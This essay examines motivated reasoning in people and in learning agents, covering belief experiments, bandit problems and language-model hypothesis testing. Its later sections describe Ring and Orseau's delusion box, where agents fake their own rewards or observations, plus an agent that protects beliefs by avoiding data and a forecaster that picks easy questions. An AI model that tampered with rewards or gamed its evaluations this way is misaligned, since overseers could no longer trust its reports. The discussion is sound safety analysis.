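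The control group matters because people often choose sources badly even when they have no belief they want to protect. *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) found that many people picked the less useful of two biased sources, most commonly by seeking confirmation of what they already thought. Such errors should also affect beliefs about a random number, so the difference between Castagnetti and Schmacker's two groups is good evidence of a motive. Even so, about two thirds of the people with something at stake looked for the best information.

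People judging their own intelligence responded less to bad news than to good news when the bad news was grey, but not when it was red. The same pattern appeared among people who had not chosen their feedback scheme, so it can't be fully explained by people who misread grey signs also choosing them. The control group responded about equally to good and bad news whatever the colour, so they evidently understood the grey signs.

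Enke's participants overlooked hidden numbers in which they had no personal stake, so that study couldn't show whether wanting a particular answer makes such errors worse. Castagnetti and Schmacker's comparison suggests that it does. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, found something similar when people received hints about their intelligence that might be copies of one another. Two independent hints that are each right two times in three should raise a 50 per cent probability to 80 per cent, while a hint and its copy should raise it only to 67 per cent. People generally underestimated how likely identical hints were to come from one source, especially when the hints were flattering. This difference between flattering and unflattering hints disappeared in a control condition.

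Castagnetti and Schmacker's result also shows why it is hard to say what share of motivated reasoning comes from selection. Suppose a woman in the bottom half starts out thinking she has a 50 per cent chance of being in the top half. She then receives two bad signals and one good one, each right two times in three. If she weighs them correctly, she lowers her estimate to 33 per cent. If the bad signals are grey signs and she gives them half weight, together they cancel the good one, and her estimate stays at 50 per cent.

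She would end at 33 per cent if she chose grey signs but read them properly, or if she was inclined to dismiss grey signs but somebody gave her red ones. The distortion occurs only if she both chooses grey signs and misreads them, so preventing either would remove all of it. In such a case, it makes no sense to add up separate contributions from selection and evaluation.

The change in people's beliefs over the whole experiment fits this. People who chose less informative feedback that made bad news inconspicuous remained overconfident about their intelligence, while those who received explicit bad news were, on average, no longer overconfident at the end.

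The finding might explain why earlier studies disagreed, if those that found a bias towards good news left more room for interpretation. To check this, someone would have to rate how plainly each experiment presented its bad news, preferably without knowing the results.

Castagnetti and Schmacker summarise a related experiment by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, in which many advisers put off finding out whether the product they were supposed to recommend was good for the client. These advisers also tended to underreact to the information when it conflicted with their own financial interest. Some people seem to arrange to receive bad news in a form, or at a time, that makes it easier to ignore.

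### Sources of unknown quality

Wishes can also affect how much people trust a source when they are unsure of its accuracy. Nieman Lab's *This study shows how people reason their way through echo chambers* (2021) describes an experiment co-authored by the economist Ryan Oprea, in which each participant shared an "echo chamber" with one other person. Oprea explains that people don't know how accurate the other person's beliefs are. Someone with a good-sounding argument may be well informed or just repeating something from Twitter. With nothing else to go on, people used what they would like to believe to decide how much credit the other person deserved.

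Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her product is a success and a 50 per cent chance that any given colleague is informed about it. An informed colleague would be right 90 per cent of the time and an uninformed one 50 per cent, so on average a colleague is right 70 per cent of the time. If one tells her that the product is doing well, she should raise her estimate of success to 70 per cent. If a similar colleague then tells her it is doing badly, she should return to 50 per cent. But if she assumes that the first colleague is informed and the second is guessing, she ends at 90 per cent.

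Trusting people who agree with you can be reasonable, as it is for a reader who already has good reason to think a diet works. Thaler (2020) uses a design that removes this justification. Participants first answer a factual question, such as one about cancer survival rates, by giving the figure they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source then tells them that the truth is higher or lower than their figure, and they rate how likely the source is to be truthful.

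To participants, each message was equally likely, so a Bayesian would learn nothing from it about the source. But according to Thaler, motivated reasoning often leads people to trust a source more when it supports what they are motivated to believe. A companion paper applies the design to politics and to people's own performance. People on both sides see the same source and message, so any difference in trust comes from how they evaluate the information.

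Byrnes could reply that some of this evaluation is selection among thoughts. A grey sign is bad news only to someone who thinks "no comment means the bottom half", and that thought is unpleasant enough to drop. A red sign is bad news without any such inference. If dropping thoughts counts as selective data acquisition, the experiments leave little for biased weighing to explain. If the term covers only choosing sources, deciding whether to look and deciding when to stop, selection doesn't explain all motivated reasoning, because people with no choice of evidence still showed a bias in several of these studies.

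### Persuading other people

Why people have such a tendency is a separate question. One of the best-known answers comes from von Hippel and Trivers, who proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. As Rigoli summarises the argument, deceiving other members of a group can benefit the deceiver, but liars give themselves away and suffer for it. Someone who believes her own story shows fewer signs of lying, and if it turns out to be false, the group may treat her more leniently because she was sincere.

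This theory predicts that people become more biased when they have someone to persuade. Castagnetti and Schmacker's working paper cites supporting experimental papers by Schwardmann and van der Weele, Solda and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues. The published version also lists Schwardmann and van der Weele's study among those that found no difference between responses to good and bad news. Wanting to persuade others may therefore make people overconfident in some way other than by biasing how they weigh each new signal.

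If people are more biased before an audience, the reason could be that they want to persuade it or that they enjoy imagining they will win the argument. A better test would use an unpleasant belief that people benefit from convincing others of. For example, a woman seeking compensation for a back injury gains if others think her back is very bad. The persuasion theory predicts that she will come to believe this herself. If people mainly avoid unpleasant thoughts, she should find it easier to exaggerate to the insurer than to herself.

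### A short-range planner against a long-range one

In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, John Wentworth, a writer on AI alignment, objects that much motivated reasoning has no audience. At ten in the evening he is playing the computer game Civilization and knows he should go to bed, but he thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. Other cases do have an audience, but the reasoning makes things worse. People who would do best to apologise often come up with a story in which they did nothing wrong. He grants that the theory fits some cases, such as a man who turns up two hours late for his partner and convinces himself he had good reason.

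Wentworth proposes that motivated reasoning has never been useful. He thinks people have an old, short-sighted system for judging plans, which looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that accounts for the long term and other people's reactions. The short-sighted system tries out thoughts on the rest of the brain and repeats those that feel good. When the long-range system resists, the thoughts that get past it are excuses. Evolution has not had time to make the two work together, because general long-range planning is recent and unique to humans.

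Wentworth's account implies that people reason in a biased way mainly when they can gain something soon by overruling a longer-term plan. A commenter on the post points out that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket and competitors overrate their chances, without any obvious short-term benefit. The account could cover these cases if the hopeful belief is itself pleasant, but then it would no longer need a conflict between two planners.

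It also makes an unusual prediction about which kinds of self-deception should be easy. Someone who would enjoy going to bed but must stay up late for an important deadline should find excuses for sleeping, while someone who wants to stay up and has nothing to do in the morning should need no excuses.

### Beliefs chosen for their payoff

Rigoli's model treats a belief as an unconscious decision. The brain first works out the probability of each hypothesis correctly, and then accepts the one with the best expected payoff, much as Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stood to gain. If $A$ is the hypothesis the person accepts, $H$ the one that is true and $O$ the evidence, the value of accepting $A$ is

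$$V(A) = \sum_H V(A,H)\,P(H \mid O).$$

In Rigoli's example, the evidence makes dramatic climate change only 20 per cent likely. Believing in it is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the belief has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If denying it has an expected value of 2, a person will believe in it even though it is unlikely. Rigoli caps these values so that a huge reward could not make people believe something absurd.

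The model predicts no general tendency towards optimism. Suppose that a person would be happier by an amount $b$ if $H$ were true. She gets this benefit whether she believes $H$ or not, so it adds $b \times P(H \mid O)$ to the value of both beliefs and cancels out. Only the consequences of holding the belief matter. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* gives the opposite result, because in its formula the probability of a state rises with how good the state would be.

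Rigoli's model predicts that people will favor beliefs that help them avoid the more harmful mistake, even when those beliefs are pessimistic. Overlooking a cancer is much worse than worrying about a harmless lump, so the model predicts that people will overestimate their risk of cancer. Rigoli cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people read about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some are deadly. They rated a poisonous apple as more likely when the child's father could build a fence in response to their estimate than when he could do nothing.

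Rigoli considers the evidence for effects like this more consistent than the evidence for optimism or pessimism, though there is less of it and it mostly concerns unpleasant events. However, the orchard result may not reflect what participants believe, because a participant who wants the father to build the fence has a reason to report a high risk whatever she thinks the risk is.

Castagnetti and Schmacker's colour result is also hard to explain with Rigoli's model. Red and grey signs were equally informative, and a person gained or lost the same amount by believing herself clever whichever colour she saw. Rigoli would have to add that ignoring a red sign has worse consequences or is more difficult. Since the values in the model can differ from person to person, it can't be falsified without an independent measure of them.

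### People who approve of biased belief

All of these accounts can accept that people hide their bias from themselves. Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" assumes that they do, because people who valued impartial reasoning would stop if they caught themselves reasoning with bias. In the doctoral dissertation *Believe What You Will* (University of British Columbia), Jettinghoff (2025) asked people whether they value impartial reasoning. Many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals influence their factual beliefs, alongside accuracy.

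Participants who said they approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias in their reasoning, while those who disapproved showed no sign of one. If approval makes people biased, self-deception may not be necessary, and persuading someone that wishful belief is wrong should make them more accurate. None of the other accounts clearly predicts that effect. But people may also come to approve of whatever they already do. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change people's standards and then measure their bias.

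Disapproval did not always protect people from bias. Jettinghoff also found that participants who claimed to go only by evidence were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it supported a conclusion they had a moral reason to want. They may not have seen this as bias, in which case the illusion of objectivity still explains some motivated cognition.

### A by-product of planning

In a comment replying to Wentworth's post, Byrnes compares motivated reasoning to the human inability to fly, which needs no special explanation because it is the default. Any brain that plans by dropping unpleasant thoughts will have this problem, and he doubts that evolution could easily have removed it without replacing that whole way of planning.

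Byrnes's account requires no listener, unlike the persuasion theory, and no second planner, unlike Wentworth's. It predicts that even a person with a single, consistent set of long-term goals will avoid thinking about how they might fail. It also predicts that bias will depend on how easily a person can turn away from a thought, even if nothing else about the evidence changes. The red and grey signs come closest to testing this, and the result is what he would expect. However, Castagnetti and Schmacker did not measure what people were thinking, and a defender of the persuasion theory could say that an explicit rejection is harder to explain away to others.

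The accounts can each be partly right. Byrnes describes how a brain might produce motivated reasoning, while von Hippel and Trivers explain why evolution might have favoured or at least tolerated it. Some people may also notice that they reason this way and approve of it.

Byrnes and Wentworth disagree most plainly about animals. Byrnes thinks other mammals plan by the same basic method as humans and should share the weakness, whereas Wentworth thinks it appeared with human long-range planning. If many other mammals shared it, Wentworth would see that as much stronger evidence that motivated reasoning is useful, because evolution would have had far longer to remove it. Byrnes would see it as a sign that the problem is hard to remove.

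Byrnes asks how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse ever engages in motivated reasoning. An experimenter could start by letting mice look at a light that shows whether food is coming, and see whether they look less when food is unlikely. The mice would also need some way to use the information, since otherwise ignoring it would do them no harm. To show that looking less had made the mice too hopeful, the experimenter would need a second measure, such as how long they keep waiting at an empty feeder.

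## Agents that learn from the data their actions produce

A programmer knows what a learning program's reward depends on and can record everything the program observes, whereas researchers can't ask a mouse what it was hoping for. Studying programs therefore makes it easier to tell which parts of the loop between action and learning require a wish to believe something and which would happen without one.

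In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from the results. Its policy determines its training data, because it observes only the results of the actions it takes. This alone can give even a very simple agent a lasting false belief.

### Two failures and no third attempt

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that option A gives a reward 50 per cent of the time. Option B gives a reward 60 per cent of the time, but the agent can learn this only by trying B. It tries B twice, and from then on it chooses B if B's observed average is at least 50 per cent, and A otherwise.

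B fails both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The agent then has an average of zero for B and switches to A. It learns nothing about B from taking A, so B's average stays at zero and the agent never tries B again.

The agent can also abandon B later, since it leaves as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes. Starting from level, the chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. After two successes, the failures have three places to make up, and the chance is $(2/3)^3$, or 8/27. The total probability of abandoning B is therefore

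$$0.16 + 0.48 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.36 \times \tfrac{8}{27} \approx 0.59.$$

The agent settles permanently on the worse option more than half the time. Each agent that does so loses an average of 0.1 payments a round, however long it continues.

Computer scientists call this rule "greedy" because it always picks the option that looks best now. They call the choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine nicknamed the one-armed bandit.

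### When giving up is the best plan

Unlike the greedy agent, an agent that plans ahead considers what another try might teach it, but it may still be right to give up. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller who does not know what customers will pay often faces a bandit problem, with prices as the options. She should experiment with her prices. But as *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains, even the best plan may leave her partly ignorant because experiments cost money. Economists call this incomplete learning.

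The two-option example shows how it can happen. Suppose that the agent values a payment one round later at 93 per cent of a payment now, and that at the start it considers every success rate for B equally likely. After two failures, Bayes' rule gives B an expected success rate of 25 per cent, so another try costs the agent 0.25 payments on average compared with taking A. Suppose, generously, that one more try would reveal B's exact rate, $\theta$. The agent would use B from then on only if it was better than A, and the expected gain per round would be

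$$\int_{1/2}^{1} \left(\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) 3(1-\theta)^2 \, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{64}.$$

With this discounting, all later rounds together count as 0.93/0.07, or about 13.3 rounds. The information is therefore worth at most 13.3/64, or 0.21, which is less than the immediate reward the agent would give up to get it. The agent should abandon B for good after the second failure, although a second try was worthwhile after the first. If B's true success rate is 60 per cent, this far-sighted agent gives up after two tries in the same 16 per cent of cases as the greedy one.

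The conclusion depends on discounting later rewards. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the corresponding rule leads to complete learning when later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

Loginova and Taylor's version of Rothschild's problem has a seller and two customers. Suppose each customer will pay up to £100 with some unknown probability, the same for both, and otherwise up to £60. The seller considers every probability equally likely. If she charges £60, both customers buy, and she earns £120 but learns nothing about the probability. If she charges the first customer £100 and then sets the second price according to whether the first customer bought, she expects to earn about £113. She should therefore charge both customers £60. If the lower amount were £53 instead, she would expect about £110 from trying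 £100 first and £106 from charging both customers £53, so she should try the higher price first.

Learning is harder still when the customer knows that the seller is learning. Loginova and Taylor show that a repeat customer may turn down a price she would otherwise accept, so that the seller will think she has little to spend and charge less next time. The seller often does best by setting a price that reveals nothing about her.

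A lasting false belief is therefore poor evidence even of a mistake, let alone of motivated reasoning.

### Averages that come out too low

Agents like these also underestimate their options on average. Denrell's formula gives the size of this bias for a single option sampled in two stages. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) had already proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the bias affects every option under many common learning rules.

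Their proof needs two conditions. First, if the agent would choose an option with a low average, it would also choose that option with a higher one, other things being equal. Second, when the agent passes over an option, that option's exact results do not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, no option's expected average is above its true value. The expected average equals the true value only if the number of times the agent tries the option does not depend on that option's results. With two options, the first condition is enough.

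In their smallest example, an agent has three tries to divide between option A, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and option B, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The agent knows neither rate. It tries each option once, then tries the more successful one again, choosing A if they are tied. B gets a second try only if it succeeded and A failed, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In those cases, B's average is 1 after the first try, and the second try lowers it to 0.8 on average. B's expected average is therefore 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54. A similar calculation gives 0.425 for A, so both options look worse on average than they are.

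Nie and colleagues explain why this is compatible with the "winner's curse", the tendency of the best-looking option to have been lucky. In any one run, the option with the highest average probably looks better than it is, but a different option may come out on top in the next run. Averaged over many runs, each option still looks worse than it is.

In simulations of four learning rules with five options and 100 draws, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59 to 74 per cent of runs, depending on the rule.

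### What exploration and reweighting repair

An agent can avoid getting stuck by sometimes trying options that look inferior. One method is to choose at random in, for example, 10 per cent of rounds. With two options, the agent then tries B about once every 20 rounds even after two failures, and eventually finds out that B is better. Nie and colleagues report that the bias under this method is essentially zero after many rounds.

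Another method is an exploration bonus, which the agent adds to an option's average when it has little data about that option. For instance, the bonus for B could be

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the current round and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried B. After two failures, B's average is zero and its bonus is at first too small to matter. But the bonus grows slowly while the agent takes A, and it passes 0.5 in round 259. The agent then tries B again. If B succeeds, the agent goes on trying it, and if it fails, the agent waits until about round 4,160. Because the bonus can grow without limit, no run of bad luck is final.

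In Nie and colleagues' simulations, a more elaborate bonus rule soon removed the bias in the estimated value of the best option, whereas under the greedy rule that bias levelled off but persisted. The bonus rule could still lead the agent to underestimate the inferior options, but it had little need for accurate estimates of those.

Reweighting corrects the estimate without changing the agent's choices. An analyst divides each result by the probability that the agent would choose that option at that moment, so a result from a choice with a 5 per cent chance counts 20 times. This removes the bias, but one lucky success can then change the estimate a lot. In four sets of simulations, Nie and colleagues found that the reweighted estimate's mean squared error was about 2.4 to 4 times that of a plain average. Reweighting also can't help if the agent had no chance of choosing an option, because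 there are no results to reweight.

Nie and colleagues propose a less erratic correction. They calculate how likely the observed choices were under the agent's rule and adjust the estimates accordingly. In short simulations, this removed 82 to 98 per cent of the bias. But the analyst has to know the rule, and the agent has to add some randomness to its choices. The manager could make a similar correction if she remembered how she had decided which letters to open.

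Exploration does not help if the rewards are misleading. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a delivery company that pays its riders for good performance. Strong incentives lead riders to press customers for good ratings, so measured performance rises faster than real performance. The company concludes that incentives work very well, strengthens them, and collects new data that are even more distorted.

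In a simple version of their model, the company's next estimate of how well incentives work is

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta^* + \beta\,\theta_{\text{now}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true effect, $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the estimate behind the present policy, and $\beta$ is the strength of the distortion. Let the true effect be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.2. A company that starts with the right policy will estimate 1.2, then 1.24, then 1.248, and settle at 1.25. The distortion alone accounts for an error of 0.2, and acting on the mistaken estimates adds another 0.05. Li and colleagues call this extra error "reinforcement bias".

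Trying other incentive levels at random would not remove the distortion, because those results would be distorted too. Li and colleagues instead use instrumental variables, which are outside influences on the company's decisions that are unrelated to the measurement error. The same feedback could affect a person who misjudges evidence and also chooses what to look at next, because each misjudgement would influence what evidence she sees later.

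### Many users, each exploring a little

People who share their results might together explore enough without anyone planning it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) considers people who use an AI system and tell others which ways of prompting it worked. Each person makes several attempts, so she has some reason to experiment for her own benefit. For example, she might ask for a CV four times and keep the best version.

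Banihashem and colleagues prove that these small amounts of exploration usually do not add up, even over thousands of users. In their model, users choose between two options with unknown success rates, every user sees all earlier results, and each attempt slightly reduces the user's payoff. For any fixed number of attempts per user, there is some chance that the whole group permanently gives up on the better option, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of users.

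Every new user starts with the same evidence as the last one. Once the evidence against an option is strong enough that trying it a few times is not worth the trouble, nobody tries it, and the next user faces the same decision. To change this, someone has to try the neglected option for the sake of later users.

One exception is when each option always gives the same result and users care only about their best attempt. The first user can then try both options and find the better one for everyone. Earlier research that Banihashem and colleagues cite also found that greedy learning can work well when circumstances vary enough from one decision to the next. A diner who sometimes has to eat wherever her friends have booked gets some of this variety without looking for it.

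### Models that are accurate where the agent has been

More sophisticated agents learn a world model and use it to plan, comparing the predicted results of many actions before taking one. The model is most accurate about situations that the policy has often produced, but the planner may evaluate actions the agent has never taken.

Suppose a delivery robot has driven the main road a hundred times and has learned that the trip takes 30 minutes. It has never driven any of 20 back routes, which each take 35 minutes. Its model estimates their times from a map, and the estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time. The lowest of the 20 estimates is about 19 minutes too low on average, so the robot sets off on a back route with a predicted time of about 16 minutes.

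The model's predictions had no overall bias. The planner introduced one by searching for the best prediction, which tends to be the one with the largest error in the favourable direction. This is the winner's curse again, and it gets worse as the planner compares more untried routes.

The robot corrects this kind of error by driving the route. Because of the hot stove effect, it does not correct the opposite kind, such as a prediction of 40 minutes for a route that takes 25. An agent that has to plan from a fixed set of recordings does not correct either kind.

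Designers can discourage bad plans by adding a penalty for uncertainty. If the planner adds 20 minutes to the predicted time of every untried route, the fastest of them is predicted to take about 36 minutes, and the robot stays on the main road. But the penalty also stops it from discovering a faster route. An exploration bonus instead makes untried routes more attractive, though it makes some early trips slower. A bonus makes sense when the robot can tolerate mistakes and collect more data; otherwise, a penalty makes more sense.

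*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert et al., 2020) describes a related problem. Designers usually train a world model to predict the next observation but use it to choose actions, and Lambert and colleagues showed that better predictions did not always lead to better performance. A model can have a low average error because it predicts well on the main road, where nearly all of its data come from, and still be useless for comparing back routes.

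None of this gives the robot a belief preference. Its reward depends on how long the trips take, so accurate times for all 20 routes would only help it.

A careless programmer could change that by rewarding the robot for a short predicted trip instead of a short actual one. The robot would then get the most reward by never driving its favourite back route, because a single trip would raise the prediction from 16 minutes to 35. It would have a reason to protect a belief by avoiding information. A Bayesian robot would have no such reason, because it would already have allowed for the shortest of 20 guesses probably being too low. Avoiding information can increase the robot's reward on average only if the reward depends on the belief and the robot neglects how the planner selected the guess.

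### An agent that can choose its observations

An agent might also go further than avoiding data and produce its own. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the rest of the world. Whatever the world sends, $o^e_t$, passes through the box before it reaches the agent:

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t).$$

The agent programs the function $d$ as part of its action $a_t$. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace any observation with one it prefers. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four learn about their environment and plan perfectly, and differ only in what counts as success.

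The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. If it expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

With an average reward of 0.5, for example, the threshold is 2/3.

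The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is a certain sequence of observations and it can fake that sequence faster than it can bring it about. The prediction-seeking agent is scored on how well it predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations perfectly predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent gains by ruling out hypotheses about the world. It learns little from observations it generates itself, so it has no reason to use the box consistently.

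In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau set out these arguments formally but not as complete proofs. He also considers the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to be a general solution. He proposes defining success by the state of the world, as the agent's model represents it, instead of by what the agent observes. An agent that wants the room to be clean would then gain nothing from a picture of a clean room.

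This depends on the model being right. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The result also depends on when the agent consults its model. An agent that uses its present model to judge a plan can foresee that the delusion box would leave the room dirty. But if its reward depends on its model's later output, it may gain by making that model inaccurate, like the robot rewarded for its own predictions.

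An agent that uses the box may believe nothing false, even though the box can look like an extreme form of motivated reasoning. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. It seeks a certain observation rather than a certain belief, and it can know that it is faking the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, do lose information about the world, because they have to replace the observations that would have provided it.

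Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose program the environment can alter or delete. Under certain conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own observations and rewards, has the same best plan as an agent that only wants to survive. It can give itself maximum reward as long as nothing interferes, so it needs accurate beliefs about anything that might.

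Even the survival agent can end up with gaps in its knowledge. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience, the agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed testing learning agents in more realistic environments that contained delusion boxes. For example, an agent in a detailed physical simulation might be able to change the light reaching its own sensors. The paper also suggested training agents that see their reward only some of the time, and perhaps have to ask for it.

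### Byrnes's argument about AI

In his 2023 post on valence and beliefs, Byrnes guesses that even someone writing a human-level AI from scratch would have no practical way to stop its desires from affecting its beliefs at least slightly. He grants that the persuasion theory is probably partly true, but suspects that the problem is more basic. Designers might therefore be unable to avoid motivated reasoning altogether, even if they never reward an AI for its beliefs.

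He argues from two possibilities.

1. The AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and pick out the most useful information to learn from. Its desires then influence which thoughts it pursues and what it learns, so it will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning.
2. The AI cannot do this. Its desires then have no such route to its beliefs, but Byrnes finds it hard to believe that such an AI could ever do innovative science as well as a human. His examples were GPT-4 and AIXItl, a computable version of the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs.

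The argument does not imply that advanced AI will be badly deluded. Byrnes jokes that people who want an AI to have accurate beliefs should send it to classes on rationality and have it read Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, a book about seeing things as they are. He adds that a sufficiently clever AI would realize on its own that accurate beliefs are valuable and learn habits that corrected most of the damage.

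The first possibility also covers a wide range of cases. An agent that directs its own learning will have gaps in its knowledge, as the agent that abandoned option B does, but those gaps result from what it found worth doing. Motivated reasoning in the narrower sense also requires the agent to stop thinking about some conclusions because it finds them unpleasant to think about. Byrnes assumes that an agent that plans by keeping attractive thoughts and dropping unattractive ones will do this, and that any capable planner will plan in roughly this way. The second assumption has less support, since the only human-level planners he could observe were human.

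### A separate judge for finding faults

One commenter on the post doubted that the problem was so basic. The commenter argued that humans judge every thought in much the same way, whatever they are trying to do, but that an AI might be able to adjust its standards. For example, when looking for flaws in a widget, it could treat finding one as a success.

With the invented numbers from the widget example, the search for flaws scored −4. If a separate evaluator counted a discovered flaw as +3 instead of −3, the search would score +2 and continue.

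Byrnes replied that he did not rule this out but had a low-confidence guess that it would fail. He doubted that planning and fault-finding are cleanly separate, since a good designer probably mixes them from moment to moment. He added that an agent has to decide how much time to spend on each, so it needs a common scale to compare them and has to learn from experience how to divide its time. If the method worked at all, he thought, the result would be almost the same as an AI that had learned good habits of thought.

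His second point is stronger. A fault-finding evaluator can keep a search going, but something else has to start it. If the ordinary planner makes that decision and expects the search to bring unwelcome news, it can choose not to switch evaluators. A programmer could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of computing time for fault-finding, but the AI would then spend too much time on safe designs and too little on dangerous ones. Another possibility is to use a second AI that gains only by finding flaws, as human organisations do with red teams. The first AI would then have no control over whether the search took place, although it might still dismiss the results too quickly.

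### Rewarding good forecasts

Another commenter suggested training AIs whose only built-in drive was to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. Such training could also produce classifiers that recognised good reasoning habits. An AI that had to follow those habits would find it harder to believe or argue for something false, even under pressure.

Byrnes liked rewarding good forecasts, though he would not want this to be the only motivation of an AI that acted in the world. He thought the classifiers were largely redundant for the kind of AI he had in mind, because it already has a part that learns to judge thoughts by their results. If forecasting determined the reward, that part would come to favour the habits of thought that produced good forecasts.

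Forecasting gives an AI prompt feedback, like the feedback that discourages people from fooling themselves about whether they need an umbrella. But Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent shows that this safeguard can fail if the AI also controls what it has to predict. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). An honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 on a question with even odds, and about 0.01 on one that is 99 per cent certain. An AI that wanted a low penalty would therefore answer only easy questions if it could choose. To prevent this, somebody else has to set the questions, and the AI must not be able to influence the outcomes.

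Tournaments also need questions with clear answers that become known reasonably soon. An AI could learn excellent habits on such questions and still fail to apply them to its own long-term plans.

### From GPT-4 to the systems of 2026

Byrnes classed GPT-4 as a system that could not direct its own thinking and learning. That description fits many language models of 2026 less well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem before they answer, and they let the models search for information, write and run programs, and decide when a task is finished. Such a model chooses which ideas to pursue and which evidence to collect, so if Byrnes's argument is right, we should expect some motivated reasoning.

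The loop is shorter than in a person, however, because a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed while it works. What it reads affects its conclusions only for the rest of the task. The loop can run across tasks if the model keeps notes, or if developers use records of its work to train the next version. With such training, the old model's choices determine the new model's data, and the records will lack whatever the old model never tried.

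Even if a language model searched one-sidedly, that would be weak evidence for Byrnes's mechanism. These models first learn by predicting human writing, which contains plenty of motivated reasoning they could imitate. A model might also search for support because the user's question was slanted, as people did in Leung and Urminsky's experiments.

A better test would change only what the model is rewarded for. Suppose developers train one copy of a model with a reward for reporting that its program works and another with a reward for each real bug it finds, then ask both to check the same code. If Byrnes is right, the first copy should run fewer of the tests that might expose a fault and stop sooner when the early ones pass. If it ran the same tests as the second copy but misreported the results, that would be dishonesty or biased evaluation, not selective data acquisition.

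## Language models that choose what to search for or test

In 2026, two groups of researchers used tasks adapted from psychology to study how language models choose which experiments to run and which documents to open.

### Two, four, six

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase.

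Suppose a woman guesses that the numbers go up by two. She tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hears "yes" both times. This positive test strategy means testing a hypothesis mainly on cases where it predicts a "yes". Every set that fits her guess also fits Wason's rule, "increasing", so no test of this kind can prove her wrong. If she thinks the two rules are equally likely, a "yes" to 8, 10, 12 has a likelihood ratio of one, and she should stay at 50 per cent. Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, because only "increasing" allows it.

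Wason calculated the ratio of tests that contradicted a person's current guess to tests that fitted it. The ratio was 1.79 among the six people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among the rest.

Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that positive tests are not always a mistake. If the woman guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 is a positive test, and the answer "no" refutes her guess. Testing numbers that don't increase would be useless, since the answer would always be "no". Positive tests fail when the true rule is broader than the guess, and people usually can't know beforehand whether it is.

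### How the models chose their tests

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this task to eight language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the leading systems of autumn 2026. They ran three of the eight with and without a thinking mode, in which the model works through the problem in text before it answers.

Each game started with three numbers that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −77, 75 and −47 are all odd, the middle number is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3. In each of 45 turns, the model stated a guess at the hidden rule and then tested three numbers. A second model turned each guess into a short program that checked whether the next three numbers fitted the guess.

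With plain instructions, the models ran between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting tests for every fitting one. If $r$ is this ratio, the share of tests that contradict the guess is

$$\frac{r}{1+r},$$

or between 12 and 42 per cent. Success varied more widely. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model found the rule in 6 per cent of games without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73 per cent.

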